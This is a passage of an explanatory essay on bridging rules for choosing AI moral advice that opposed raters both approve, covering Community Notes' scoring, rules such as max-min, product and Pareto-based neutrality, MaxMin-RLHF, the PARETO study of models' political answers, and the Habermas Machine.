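The original model is still the main part of Community Notes. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) gives the same formula, penalties and thresholds for what X now calls the Core model. Outsiders can check this in some detail, because X publishes the notes and ratings every day and releases its scoring code with each update. *Request a Note* (2025) reports that 99.7% of the labels from a rerun of the algorithm matched those on the live system.

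By March 2024, however, X had other models alongside the Core model, called Expansion, ExpansionPlus and Group, and it was adding topic models, which it introduced in its *Guide update for Topic Models* (2024). X had found that a single factor did not represent people's viewpoints equally well on every subject. Two people may agree about politics but disagree about football, for example. X therefore sorts posts into topics, starting from lists of words such as "Messi" and "Ronaldo", and fits a separate model to the notes on each topic.

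A topic model can only prevent a note from being labelled helpful. It does so when it gives the note an intercept below 0.25 or a factor more than 0.5 from zero, even if the Core model would allow the label. This check applies only when the note has enough raters on both sides of the topic. Topic models bring Community Notes a little closer to judging who opposes whom on each question separately, though a topic is still much broader than a single dilemma.

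Another addition treats the two sides explicitly as groups. In a February 2025 version of its guide, X describes a rule that can reject a note once it has at least three raters with positive factors and at least three with negative ones. The rule averages each group's helpfulness ratings and labels the note unhelpful if neither average is above 0.4 and the mean of the two is 0.3 or less. Like the first calculation above, it gives both groups the same weight regardless of size.

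X now also delays notes after they cross the threshold. A March 2025 version of the guide describes a minimum delay of 30 minutes, which gives more people time to rate the note. X can delay a note for up to 180 minutes more if a separate statistical model flags that it seems likely to lose its helpful label. Matrix factorisation still determines the final label, which X freezes after two weeks.

Raters can also try to coordinate. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace community notes* reports that users of the messaging app Telegram have tried to push particular fact-checks. *Gaming Consensus*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, used historical data and found that coordinated raters could have lifted up to 10.7% of lower-quality notes over the threshold. The researchers tested only the matrix factorisation at the core of the system, without the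 other protections, and have since added countermeasures to X's algorithm.

According to an unofficial copy of its announcements, X has also introduced a check for notes that are about to be labelled helpful but score significantly lower with randomly sampled raters. Birdwatch had let people choose what to rate from the start, and random sampling addresses this weakness. A developer who recruits people to judge moral advice can avoid much of the problem by assigning the replies at random.

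Since 2025, developers have also been able to enrol AI systems as note writers, which propose notes through X's programming interface. R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026), a think-tank study of the seven months to March 2026, counted 24 active AI writers. They produced 31,464 notes, or 7.4% of the total, and their notes earned the helpful label more than twice as often as notes by people. This may reflect the posts they worked on rather than better writing. X's announcements describe AI writers as working on posts for which users had requested a note, and successful notes may be easier to write for those posts.

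X also offers Collaborative Notes, which an AI system drafts and contributors improve. AI writers now receive people's ratings of their earlier notes, so their developers can tune them to score higher.

The bridging requirement has remained in place throughout. R Street describes notes with dozens of ratings, most of them favourable, that still do not appear because the support comes mainly from one side. They stay in the "needs more ratings" category in case raters on the other side later find them helpful. As a result, many useful notes may never appear, which Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, regard as a flaw in the design.

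### Differences between notes and moral advice

A note usually concerns something that readers can check, such as when someone filmed a video or whether a politician said the quoted words. This affects both what the algorithm selects and how researchers can evaluate it. Wojcik and colleagues counted a note as a success when it made people less likely to agree with a tweet. They could do so because they had good grounds to think that the tweet was misleading. If a reply about the fraudulent friend made people 41% less likely to think that the user should keep quiet, that would be an improvement only if the user should report her, which is the question that divides the raters. The trolley experiment also showed that advice can shift people's moral judgments as much without supporting arguments as with them.

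The surveys suggest that the algorithm can find notes that opposed groups both find useful, and that these notes also tend to correct misunderstandings. The second finding has no equivalent for moral advice, because there is no answer key to check a selected reply against.

Raters of notes also answer a different question, whether a note is helpful, and a note rarely tells anyone what to do. A politician's supporter can accept that a favourable quotation is fake, rate the note helpful and still support the politician. Wojcik and colleagues suggested that some people in their survey similarly accepted a note's correction but still felt that the tweet expressed a larger truth. Among people who saw a note, agreement with a tweet's claim was only weakly related to calling the tweet accurate (a correlation of 0.29, compared with 0.45 among those who saw no note).

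With moral advice, the user is asking about the larger truth. A rater in the "don't report" camp might find a reply that recommends reporting helpful because it explains the likely penalty, but still think it would be wrong to send that reply. This rater would approve the reply if asked "Was this helpful?" but not if asked "Is this what the user should be told?" The same reply could therefore pass a bridging rule under the first wording and fail it under the second.

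Notes and moral advice also differ in what a writer can remove to win over the other side. According to Wojcik and colleagues, one advantage of having many contributors is that the algorithm can choose the least polarising of several equally good notes. A writer can cut a sarcastic remark about a politician from a note and keep the correction. A reply to the user with the fraudulent friend can lose its sarcasm too, but its most divisive part is probably the recommendation itself.

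## Which other rules reward approval from opposed raters, and which raters count as opposed?

If raters have stated their verdicts, a simplified version of the Community Notes formula equals the mean of the two camps' approval. Other bridging rules combine the same two figures differently and can produce different rankings of the same replies. All of these rules require someone to decide who belongs to which camp.

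### Four ways to score a reply

Let *A* be the share of the first camp that approves a reply, *B* the share of the second camp that approves it, and *w* the first camp's share of all raters.

| Rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Overall approval | *wA* + (1 − *w*)*B* |
| Camp mean | (*A* + *B*)/2 |
| Max-min rule | The smaller of *A* and *B* |
| Product rule | *A* × *B* |

Only overall approval depends on the size of the camps. The max-min rule scores a reply by its approval in the camp that likes it least. Remesh, a platform where participants answer a question and then vote on each other's answers, has used this rule to find common ground. Konya and colleagues ran a Remesh process with more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders in 2024. They expected unequal numbers from each side and did not want to turn anyone away, so they needed a process that kept the larger group from outvoting the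 smaller. Each statement in the final set had support from at least 84% of the participants on each side.

Polis uses the product rule. For each group, it estimates the chance that a random member would agree with a comment as (agrees + 1)/(votes + 2), then multiplies the estimates. The Computational Democracy Project, the organisation behind Polis, calls the result group-informed consensus. The added 1 and 2 prevent a few votes from producing an extreme estimate. One vote in favour gives 2/3 instead of 100%, and a group that hasn't voted gets 1/2.

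This comparison of the rules uses four replies to the user whose friend committed fraud and a new set of invented figures. As before, 70 raters are in the "report" camp and 30 are in the "don't report" camp. The first two replies recommend reporting, but the second gives reasons that opponents respect.

| Reply | "Report" camp | "Don't report" camp | Overall approval | Camp mean | Max-min | Product |
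|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sides with the majority | 90% | 20% | 69 | 55 | 20 | 0.180 |
| Committed, with reasons opponents respect | 85% | 50% | 74.5 | 67.5 | 50 | 0.425 |
| Balanced | 65% | 65% | 65 | 65 | 65 | 0.423 |
| Evasive | 55% | 60% | 56.5 | 57.5 | 55 | 0.330 |

Overall approval and the camp mean both rank the committed reply with good reasons first. The max-min rule ranks it third, below the evasive reply, because the rule uses only a reply's lowest approval in either camp, which here is 50% in the "don't report" camp. Its 30-point lead over the evasive reply in the other camp doesn't affect the ranking.

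The product rule falls between the camp mean and the max-min rule. An extra point of approval raises the product more in the camp where approval is lower. For the committed reply, a point gained in the "don't report" camp raises it 1.7 times as much as a point gained in the "report" camp (85 divided by 50). The committed reply still comes first, but narrowly. If one of its 15 supporters in the smaller camp changed their mind, the reply's product would drop to 0.397 and the balanced reply would win.

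### Maximum equal approval

Unlike the four rules, which score each reply separately, maximum equal approval compares replies with one another. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposed it as the default for controversial questions. Under this proposal, an AI system would give the answer with the highest approval rate among those that all sides approve of equally.

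Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, turned this into a formal definition with two steps. The first step removes any answer that another answer beats in one camp without doing worse in the other. The answers that remain form the Pareto frontier. The second step picks the answer on the frontier whose approval is most nearly equal in the two camps:

*y*\* = the answer *y* on the frontier with the smallest *f*(*A*, *B*)

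The function *f* measures imbalance. It can be the difference |*A* − *B*|, the size of the log ratio |log(*A*/*B*)|, or the max-min score with its sign reversed. Stray and colleagues mainly used the difference.

In the table, the balanced reply beats the evasive one in both camps, so the first step removes the evasive reply. The other three remain, with gaps of 70, 35 and 0 points, and the balanced reply wins. If nobody had written a balanced reply, no remaining reply would beat the evasive one in both camps, because the committed reply has only 50% in the "don't report" camp against the evasive reply's 60%. The evasive reply would stay on the frontier and win because its gap is only 5 points. The other two versions of *f* would also select it.

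This is less of a problem in theory. Stray and colleagues reason that small changes to a text can shift its approval slightly, so the set of possible answers has almost no gaps. If some answers on the frontier suit one camp and some suit the other, the two camps' approval must be equal at some point on it, and all three versions of *f* select that point. But a developer who tests four or eight replies may have none close to that point.

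The versions of *f* can then pick different replies. Suppose one reply has 80% approval in the first camp and 50% in the second, while another has 45% and 51%. Both are on the frontier. The difference version picks the second reply, which has 35 points less approval in the first camp and only one point more in the second. The max-min version picks the first reply. Stray and colleagues report that the choice made little difference to their own results, mainly because their balanced answers usually had nearly equal approval. The choice can matter more in a pool without such answers.

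The wording of the rating question changed between the two works. In 2025, Stray wanted to ask raters whether an answer fairly represents their view among others, and warned that this differs from asking whether it is the text they want. The 2026 study asked several questions but mainly reported agreement with "I approve of this AI response". The wording could determine how well a committed reply scores, as it could when raters are asked whether a reply is helpful.

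### Bridging without fixed camps

*The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) tries to describe these rules in a common mathematical framework. It first shows that Polis and Remesh reward different things. Suppose that 60 of 100 people approve a comment, and that the 100 are split into a group of 70 and a group of 30. The max-min rule scores the comment highest when both groups approve at the same rate, which means 42 people from the larger group and 18 from the smaller. The product rule scores it highest when each group supplies 30 approvers, which is everyone in the smaller group but only 43% of the larger.

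Their main criticism is that both platforms divide people into groups only once. Polis does this with a clustering algorithm, and Remesh usually has the groups specified in advance. A single division can miss important disagreements. Blair and colleagues instead use every other item to divide the voters into those who approve it and those who don't. They score a comment on each of these divisions and average the results:

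score of *x* = average, over all items *y*, of *b*(approval of *x* among those who approve *y*, approval of *x* among the rest)

Here *b* is a rule that combines two approval rates and may also depend on the sizes of the two groups. Blair and colleagues prove that any scoring method must have this form if it treats all voters alike, gives the same scores when every voter is duplicated, and combines the scores from two sets of items as a weighted average.

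They recommend two choices of *b*. One is 4*w*(1 − *w*)*AB*, the product rule adjusted for group size, which they call pairwise disagreement. The name comes from an equivalent calculation that finds the share of items on which each pair of the comment's supporters differ and adds up these shares, so two supporters who agree about everything add nothing to the score.

The other choice is a family of averages called the *p*-mean:

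(*wA*ᵖ + (1 − *w*)*B*ᵖ)¹ᐟᵖ

The *p*-mean equals overall approval at *p* = 1 and approaches the max-min rule as *p* falls towards minus infinity. With the figures in the table, the committed reply still has the highest score at *p* = −3. It falls behind the balanced reply at −4, but behind the evasive reply only at −11. A designer who wants to protect the smaller camp therefore has many options milder than the max-min rule. But the *p*-mean brings back the weights *w*, so the ranking again depends partly on whom the developer recruited. With equal weights, the balanced reply already leads at *p* = −1, by 65 to 63.

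Blair and colleagues tested their measures on approval votes that 2,836 people cast for the 12 candidates in the 2007 French presidential election. Both measures ranked the centrist François Bayrou first; 47% of the voters had approved of him. Their reconstruction of the Polis method ranked him 11th, apparently because of how it had clustered the voters. When the researchers hid most of the votes in a way that imitated how Polis chooses which comments to show, the reconstruction's ranking correlated negatively with its ranking from the full data. In real Polis conversations, the median share of possible votes cast was only 15.5%.

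For moral advice, however, many of the extra divisions would be irrelevant. An evasive reply divides raters into those who tolerate evasion and those who don't, which has little to do with whether they would report the friend. Blair and colleagues recognise a similar problem and suggest giving less weight to divisions based on platitudes or off-topic comments. A researcher who has asked raters for their prior verdicts already knows which division matters for agreement bias and can apply *b* to that one alone.

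### Max-min scores in training

Developers can also use rules of this kind when training a model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answers they prefer. The developer then trains the main model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) showed that a single reward model learns an average of everyone's preferences, weighted by the size of each group. In one experiment, they used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of users with different preferences. When the groups were equal in size, the reward model correctly predicted 67% of the first group's choices and 70% of the second's. When the first group was ten times as large, it predicted 72% of that group's choices but only 42% of the smaller group's, which is worse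 than the 50% expected from random guessing.

To solve this, they trained a separate reward model for each group. They gave the algorithm the number of groups, which was two, but not which users belonged to each. It assigned each user to the reward model that better predicted their choices, retrained both models on their assigned users and repeated the process. By the fourth round it had placed everyone correctly. In the final stage, the algorithm repeatedly found the group with the lowest predicted reward and adjusted the main model in that group's favour.

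In one comparison, GPT-4 used each group's preferences to judge the trained models' answers against the original model's. The max-min model won 57.5% of the time for the first group and 60% for the second. A model trained on a single reward, with the first group ten times as large, won 55% of the time for the first group and 45% for the second. So helping the minority did not seem to hurt the majority. But the test had only 50 prompts, and GPT-4 both simulated the users and judged the answers.

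The preferences in their smaller experiment were also easy to reconcile. One group wanted positive film reviews of any length and the other wanted short ones of any tone, so a short, positive review would satisfy both. But no reply can recommend both reporting the friend and keeping quiet, so raising approval in one camp may lower it in the other. The experiment shows that a max-min objective can find a compromise when one is available, but not what it would find when the verdicts are opposed.

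Later work applied similar objectives to statements meant for a whole group. In *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, Blair and Larson (2025) represented each participant with a language model that estimates how well a text fits that person's opinion. They then searched for a statement word by word, trying to raise the score of the participant it suited least. In their tests, this served the least satisfied participant better than methods that write several whole statements and then vote. They also used the product rule, but to choose a lottery over many statements, so that different participants' preferred statements could each be selected.

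### Asking, inferring and labelling

The results of all these rules depend on how the camps are defined. The Computational Democracy Project's page *Opinion Group* notes that there is no single right way to find groups in a conversation. An algorithm can cluster people by their votes, or an organiser can define groups by their responses to a few chosen comments. For moral advice, there are three main ways to define the camps.

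The most direct way to determine which raters count as opposed is to ask them for their verdict before they read the advice. This measures, for each question, the prior opinion that could bias their ratings. Stray and colleagues did this for political issues, asking each participant to choose between two positions before showing them an AI answer.

The hard part is choosing the question. For each issue, Stray and colleagues searched past surveys for the wording that best captured the main disagreement. On gun control, they found one question about protecting gun rights versus controlling gun violence, another about stricter laws, and a third about the right to own guns versus controls on ownership. Someone could support a stricter law and still think that gun rights matter more, so the wording affects which camp people end up in. No past surveys cover the user's friend, but raters can be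 asked the user's own question, which is whether to report her. Asking raters also takes up their time.

A developer can instead infer camps from past ratings, as Community Notes and Polis do. Raters answer no extra questions, the method works with data that a platform already has, and it can uncover divisions that nobody thought to ask about. It works less well for newly recruited raters, who have no rating history. Past ratings of advice also reflect raters' views on the verdict together with other tastes, such as a preference for short replies, so the inferred camps may have little to do with agreement bias.

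The third option is to group raters by labels such as party, nationality or religion. An organiser can collect these before anyone votes, and the people affected understand what the groups mean. In the Israeli–Palestinian process, it was useful to know that both Israelis and Palestinians supported a statement. Knowing that two clusters found by an algorithm supported it would have been less useful.

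Using too many labels to group raters causes problems. Konya and colleagues found that the max-min rule could reject a statement that bridged the main divide because the model predicted, perhaps wrongly, that one subgroup of a particular age or religiosity disliked it. Chance alone can cause such a rejection. If 65% of the people in every subgroup would approve a statement, and an organiser samples ten people from each of ten subgroups, there is a 63% chance that at least one subgroup will show approval of 40% or less. To reduce the risk, Konya and colleagues also kept statements that did well under the Community Notes model, even if they failed the max-min test.

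### Why ideology is a poor substitute for a verdict

Party and general ideology may be poor ways to identify opposed raters on everyday dilemmas, although survey companies often already hold this information. Political parties don't take positions on whether someone should miss a friend's birthday party to prepare for a presentation, so their supporters have no party line to follow. Everyday dilemmas also tend to involve conflicts between values that most people hold, such as loyalty to a friend and fairness to strangers. Small details can change a rater's judgment without changing their ideology. A rater might want the user to report a friend, then change their mind on learning that the friend has a sick child.

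Benefit fraud is a political subject, so party may predict verdicts on the friend's case better than it does for most dilemmas. But Stray and colleagues found that even opinions on labour unions and the death penalty were only weakly related to the liberal–conservative divide.

An invented example shows what goes wrong. Suppose the 100 raters are split evenly between two parties. In the first party, 40 think the user should report the friend and 10 do not. In the second, 30 think so and 20 do not. The camps are still 70 and 30. The reply that sides with the majority has 90% approval in the "report" camp and 20% in the other, so 38 of the 50 raters in the first party (76%) and 31 of the 50 in the second (62%) approve it.

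| Reply | First party | Second party | Max-min score by party | Max-min score by verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sides with the majority | 76% | 62% | 62 | 20 |
| Committed, with reasons opponents respect | 78% | 71% | 71 | 50 |
| Balanced | 65% | 65% | 65 | 65 |
| Evasive | 56% | 57% | 56 | 55 |

Four out of five people who disagreed with the first reply's recommendation disapproved of the reply. A developer who saw only the party figures would miss this and conclude that the reply had broad support across a political divide. Both parties contain more people who favour reporting than oppose it, so agreement bias raises the reply's approval in both, and requiring approval from both parties does not remove that bias.

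The party labels also put the committed reply first, partly because most raters in both parties already agreed with it. If most of them had opposed reporting, the same labels would have favoured replies on the other side, so this ranking isn't necessarily better than the verdict-based one.

### More than two verdicts

Many dilemmas have more than two reasonable answers. A rater might think the user should speak to the friend first and report her only if she carries on. If the researcher offers only "report" and "don't report", this rater has to join a camp whose verdict they reject.

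With three camps, a developer can still average the approval rates, multiply them or take the lowest. But the product shrinks as camps are added. A reply with 65% approval in every camp scores 0.42 with two camps and 0.27 with three, so a developer who compares scores across dilemmas with different numbers of camps should first take the square root for two camps or the cube root for three.

Treating the three verdicts as equally opposed may also be wrong, since "speak to her first" is a compromise between the other two. Counting pairs of supporters, as Blair and colleagues propose, could help because a pair can count for more when its members disagree more. A researcher might give full weight to a pair from the "report" and "don't report" camps, and half weight to a pair in which one person prefers "speak to her first". Blair and colleagues leave such alternative measures of disagreement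 to future work.

Stray thought that three to five groups might be the practical limit for testing answers. Stray and colleagues suggest choosing the groups by a rule from research on fair representation. If there are *n* people and room for *k* positions, any group of at least *n*/*k* people with sufficiently similar views is guaranteed representation. The rule therefore selects positions by how many people hold them, regardless of how plausible the designer finds them.

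If this rule is applied to the 100 raters with room for two positions, a group needs 50 members to be guaranteed a place, so the 30 raters who oppose reporting have no such guarantee. Room for four positions would lower the requirement to 25 and guarantee them a place. A group of five would need room for 20 positions, far more than Stray's limit.

### Raters with no verdict

Some raters will be undecided, and a forced choice puts those who lean slightly towards reporting in the same camp as those who are certain. If the slight leaners care less whether advice matches their view, the two camps' ratings will look more alike, and the researcher will underestimate agreement bias among people with firm views. The researcher could detect this by asking raters how sure they are.

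Undecided raters are worth including because they have no prior verdict for a recommendation to match. Their approval could therefore help check the two camps' judgments of quality. For example, if undecided raters approve a well-argued reply and a badly argued one at the same rate, the flaws in the second may be hard to notice.

Undecided raters are not entirely neutral, however. Some may be undecided because the case is new to them, some because they don't care, and some because they firmly believe it has no right answer. This last group does have a view, and a balanced or evasive reply would match it. A researcher could offer "I don't know" and "there is no right answer" as separate responses, and treat people who choose the second as their own camp.

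### Should a tiny camp have a veto?

Suppose that 95 raters favour reporting and five oppose it. Under the camp mean, each of the five counts as much as 19 of the others. If the approval rates are the same as in the earlier table, 86.5% of all raters approve of the reply that sides with the majority, and 55% approve of the evasive reply. The camp mean still puts the evasive reply ahead, by 57.5 to 55. If one more of the five approved of the reply that sides with the majority, its camp mean would rise to 65 and it would rank first.

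Part of the problem is the small sample. If half of all people who oppose reporting would approve a reply, there is a 19% chance that at most one of five sampled opponents will approve it. A developer could recruit more people from the smaller camp, since the rule ignores camp size, but finding 30 of them would require screening about 600 people.

A larger sample would not settle whether such a small camp should have this much power. Stray and colleagues defend giving each side equal weight because minorities often have less power in society, and because an information source should keep the trust of every side. They accept that equal treatment can preserve existing inequalities, but reply that people also dispute which side has more power. Their argument is about people who share a political system and must live with one another's views. It seems weaker for the user's dilemma, where the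 aim is to give one person good advice.

It is also unclear whether a 95–5 split is a real controversy. Stray suggests that if there is no debate, there is a reasonable consensus answer. He compares the problem to the one Wikipedia editors face when they decide which positions are too marginal to include. He would judge a position's importance by how many people hold it or how much it affects them. He also warns that someone could manipulate such a system by making a position seem more common than it is. Under a rule that gives each camp equal weight, a few organised raters could gain half the influence by claiming an unusual verdict.

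A cut-off, such as ignoring camps below 10%, would prevent this but create a sudden jump. A camp of 9% would have no say, while a camp of 11% would have as much say as everyone else combined.

*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule called the proportional veto core, in which a group's power to block a reply grows with its size. The idea comes from the economist Hervé Moulin's work in the early 1980s. Raters rank the candidate replies instead of approving them one by one. A group can block a reply if all its members prefer a large enough set of other replies to it. That set must contain more than 70% of the candidates for a group with 30% of the raters, and more than 95% for a group with 5%.

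Suppose there are 100 candidate replies and, within each camp, everyone ranks them in the same order. A camp of 5% can block the four replies it likes least, a camp of 30% can block 29, and a camp of 95% can block 94. The five raters who oppose reporting could block a reply that called them accomplices to fraud, but they could not normally stop the AI system from recommending that the user report the friend. This seems to suit moral advice better than giving a tiny camp either half the weight or none.

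However, the rule's result depends on the mix of candidates. Suppose only three of the 100 replies recommend reporting. The five opponents prefer the other 97 to all three, which is more than the 95% they need, so they can block every "report" reply. The 95 supporters can block most of the rest, but not their favourites among the replies that advise against reporting. The rule would then select one of those favourites, against the verdict of 95% of the raters. Chooi and colleagues write that the distribution of candidates must be broadly acceptable to the voters. A developer would have to check how many replies recommend each option before applying the rule.

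## Can one answer win approval from people who hold opposite verdicts?

If raters rejected every answer that did not take their side, the choice of bridging rule would hardly matter, because no answer would do well with both sides. Stray and colleagues tested whether raters do this by asking 7,434 people in the US to rate AI answers to questions about 20 political issues, including abortion, gun control and the minimum wage. They released the ratings as a dataset called PARETO.

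### How the PARETO study worked

The researchers chose issues that depend more on values than on facts, such as whether people favour a carbon tax rather than whether the climate is changing. For each issue they found ten questions, nearly all adapted from Reddit posts. Two were neutral, and the rest leaned mildly or strongly to one side. One neutral question was "What are your opinions on gun control?", and one strongly charged question was whether immigration officers could arrest a neighbour who had slammed his door while speaking Spanish.

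Each of the 200 questions had eight answers of about 150 words, for a total of 1,600 answers. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick each wrote one default answer with almost no instructions. GPT-5.4 also wrote one answer for each side and one balanced answer. For the one-sided answers, the researchers told it to state the arguments as facts and leave out disclaimers. The balanced answer had a short opening, a paragraph for each side and a closing remark on the trade-offs. The paragraphs for the two sides were equally long, and each side came first in half of the balanced answers.

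Each participant received four randomly chosen issues. For each issue, they chose one of two positions, with no "undecided" option, then read one answer without knowing which model wrote it and rated their agreement with seven statements, such as "I approve of this AI response". Because everyone stated a position before reading the answer, the study can't show whether stating it made people defend it more firmly.

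### Balanced answers did well on both sides

The researchers converted responses to the approval statement into scores, from 0 for "strongly disagree" to 1 for "strongly agree", and averaged them within each camp. "Conservative" and "liberal" in the table refer to a person's position on the issue, regardless of party. The last two columns show on how many of the 20 issues each type of answer was on the Pareto frontier and on how many it reached maximum equal approval.

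| Type of answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | On the frontier | Maximum equal approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative-siding | 0.74 | 0.48 | 17 | 0 |
| Liberal-siding | 0.47 | 0.75 | 14 | 0 |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 17 | 12 |
| Claude default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 13 | 2 |
| Gemini default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 7 | 3 |
| GPT default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 15 | 3 |
| Grok default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1 | 0 |
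| Llama default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 10 | 0 |

People preferred answers that took their side, but replacing a one-sided answer with a balanced one lowered approval by only about 0.06 in the favoured camp and raised it by about 0.21 in the other. Balanced answers would therefore usually win on overall approval too. By these averages, a one-sided answer would do better only if its own camp made up more than about 78% of the raters.

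A score of 0.68 is an average rating between "neither agree nor disagree" (0.5) and "agree" (0.75), not the percentage of people who approved. Quite different sets of ratings could produce it. The average would be 0.68 if 72% of raters agreed and the rest were neutral, or if 68% strongly agreed and 32% strongly disagreed.

The study's other figures rule out anything like the second pattern. Stray and colleagues averaged each person's responses to all seven statements into a single score. Scores were 0.25 or less in 4% of ratings of balanced answers, 7% for default answers and 14% for one-sided ones. They were 0.75 or more in 42% of ratings of balanced answers, 37% for default answers and 34% for one-sided ones. The remaining 54% of ratings of balanced answers fell in between, so few people disliked these answers, but most were not enthusiastic about them.

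On every issue, at least one type of answer scored above 0.60 with both camps. On school vouchers and on legal protection for hate speech, the best type reached 0.70 with both. These scores are for types of answer rather than single texts, because each text had only about 19 raters, or about nine per camp. The researchers pooled the ten answers of each type on an issue to get roughly 93 raters per camp.

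The pooling matters because small samples make the gap between camps unreliable. If individual scores typically differ from their average by 0.3 (a guess), chance would typically shift the measured gap by about 0.04 for a pooled type and 0.14 for a single text. PARETO is therefore good evidence that balanced answers as a type appeal to both camps, but it could not reliably identify the best of the 1,600 texts. Chance may also have decided which type had the smallest gap on some of the 20 issues.

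### Where balance cost more

On average, each camp's approval fell by less than 10% when a balanced answer replaced one that took its side. The most striking exception was abortion, where approval fell by 26% among people who thought it should be illegal in all or most cases. Liberals' approval of answers about moving police funding to social services fell by 14%.

Stray and colleagues attribute these drops to people who disapproved of including the other side at all, since the balanced answers always gave each side its own paragraph. That is plausible for abortion, because someone who regards it as killing may take a neutral summary as a failure to object. But paragraphs of equal length may not be equally well argued, and the researchers acknowledge elsewhere that one camp might think the AI chose weak arguments for its side. They didn't measure the quality of each side's arguments separately,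 so the study can't distinguish these explanations.

The penalty for balance nearly disappeared when participants judged fairness. People rated answers that argued for their own side about as fair as balanced ones, with an average difference of no more than 2%, even though the one-sided answers presented contested arguments as facts and did not represent the other side. Asking raters about fairness instead of approval may therefore do little to remove agreement bias.

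The results also support grouping raters by their position on each issue. Most participants took the conservative side on some of the four issues and the liberal side on others. The researchers used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which people's answers vary most. The main direction matched the left–right divide, but a second, independent direction accounted for almost as much of the variation. Still, people who took the liberal side on one issue were more likely to take it on any other.

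### The models' default answers

On average, the default answers from every model except Grok scored higher with liberals than with conservatives, by between 0.06 for Claude and 0.12 for GPT-5.4. But on school vouchers and hate speech, most of the defaults scored higher with conservatives.

Grok's average gap was only 0.01, but largely because differences on individual issues cancelled out, not because its answers were neutral. Liberals rated its answers higher than conservatives did on abortion and universal basic income, while conservatives rated them higher on deportation and taxing the wealthy. Both camps also gave it fairly low scores, which kept it off the frontier on all but one issue.

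Answers to charged questions scored lower than answers to neutral ones, and the defaults dropped the most. This could matter for moral advice, because someone who writes to an AI system about a friend may be angry or have already half decided. A developer who tested only calmly worded dilemmas might overestimate how well the answers would score.

### What participants liked and disliked

Participants also explained in their own words what they had liked or disliked. The researchers used language models and manual sorting to list common reasons, then had a model label each comment with the reasons it gave. The table shows the percentage of comments that gave some of these reasons. The upper rows cover comments from people who scored an answer at 0.75 or more, and the lower rows cover comments from people who scored it at 0.25 or less.

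| Reason | Default | One-sided | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liked: presented both sides | 29% | 14% | 66% |
| Liked: impartial even when it disagreed with the user | 19% | 16% | 40% |
| Liked: agreed with the user | 24% | 36% | 10% |
| Liked: took a reasoned stance | 20% | 26% | 9% |
| Liked: engaged with the controversy instead of refusing | 16% | 24% | 16% |
| Disliked: one-sided | 49% | 60% | 45% |
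| Disliked: unclear or incoherent | 10% | 6% | 20% |
| Disliked: did not answer the question | 15% | 10% | 18% |
| Disliked: false balance | 6% | 7% | 10% |

Some people valued being given an answer. One participant praised Grok's reply on gun control for stating its position immediately, without sugar-coating. Others welcomed the willingness to discuss a sensitive subject at all, but the researchers did not include a refusal among the eight types, so nobody directly compared answering with refusing.

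The people who complained of false balance thought that one side did not deserve a hearing. One participant who read a balanced answer on school vouchers objected that there were "not two sides of this coin". Such complaints were rare. Of about 3,700 ratings of balanced answers, 4% were very low, and a tenth of those cited false balance, which is around 15 comments.

Of the people who strongly disliked a balanced answer, 45% called it one-sided. Stray and colleagues discuss a likely cause, the hostile media effect, in which people with strong views see even-handed coverage as biased against them. If so, a rater's prior verdict can lower their approval of a balanced answer, as well as of one that contradicts them.

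### Statements written for a group

Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) tried to produce texts that a divided group could endorse in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*. They put people in the UK into groups of four or five, and each person wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower speed limits. A language model drafted 16 statements from the opinions, and a second model predicted how much each person would agree with each draft. The system selected the draft with the highest average prediction, and the group rated it.

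In one example, two people were broadly content with current speed limits and a third wanted them lowered, partly to reduce pollution. The model generated a statement that the limits were appropriate but that there should be stricter enforcement near schools and more education about fuel use and pollution. This kept the majority's verdict while addressing some of the third person's reasons for wanting lower limits.

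About half of the time, everyone in a group already agreed on which side to take. When they didn't, 65.6% of the model's statements divided the group less than the original proposal had. On 40.8% of the divided questions, a statement won at least mild agreement from everyone.

Participants preferred their favourite statement by the model to their favourite opinion by another group member 65% of the time, but the people who wrote those opinions had not been trying to find common ground. Better evidence that the statements reflected the group came from drafts that left out one or two people's opinions without their knowledge. Those people's agreement with the drafts was 0.47 points lower than the others' on a seven-point scale, although they rated the quality about the same.

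Bakker and colleagues also compared averaging the predictions, multiplying them and taking the lowest. These methods resemble the camp mean, the product rule and the max-min rule, but with individuals in place of camps. The choice of method made no reliable difference to average agreement or to the agreement of the person who agreed least. The researchers note that selecting by the average had already raised the lowest ratings. The 16 drafts may also have been too similar for the rules to choose very differently. The result does not show that the rules would agree about replies with opposed recommendations.

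In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) developed the system further and called it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It predicted how each person would rank the drafts and held a simulated election, rather than averaging predicted scores. Participants then ranked the leading drafts themselves and wrote criticisms of the winner, and the system used these to revise it.

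The researchers also ran a fairer comparison, in which one participant in each of 75 groups acted as mediator and could earn a bonus for writing a statement that the others preferred. The others chose the machine's statement 56% of the time. The mediators had some training but were not professionals, and they wrote shorter statements. The machine's statements still got more agreement after the researchers corrected for length.

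The discussions also changed people's minds. In the first of three main sets of groups, the share of groups whose members all took the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement did not increase in separate groups whose members only read and rated one another's opinions. Tessler and colleagues repeated the procedure with 200 people representative of the UK population. Groups again moved closer together, although opinions on Brexit did not change.

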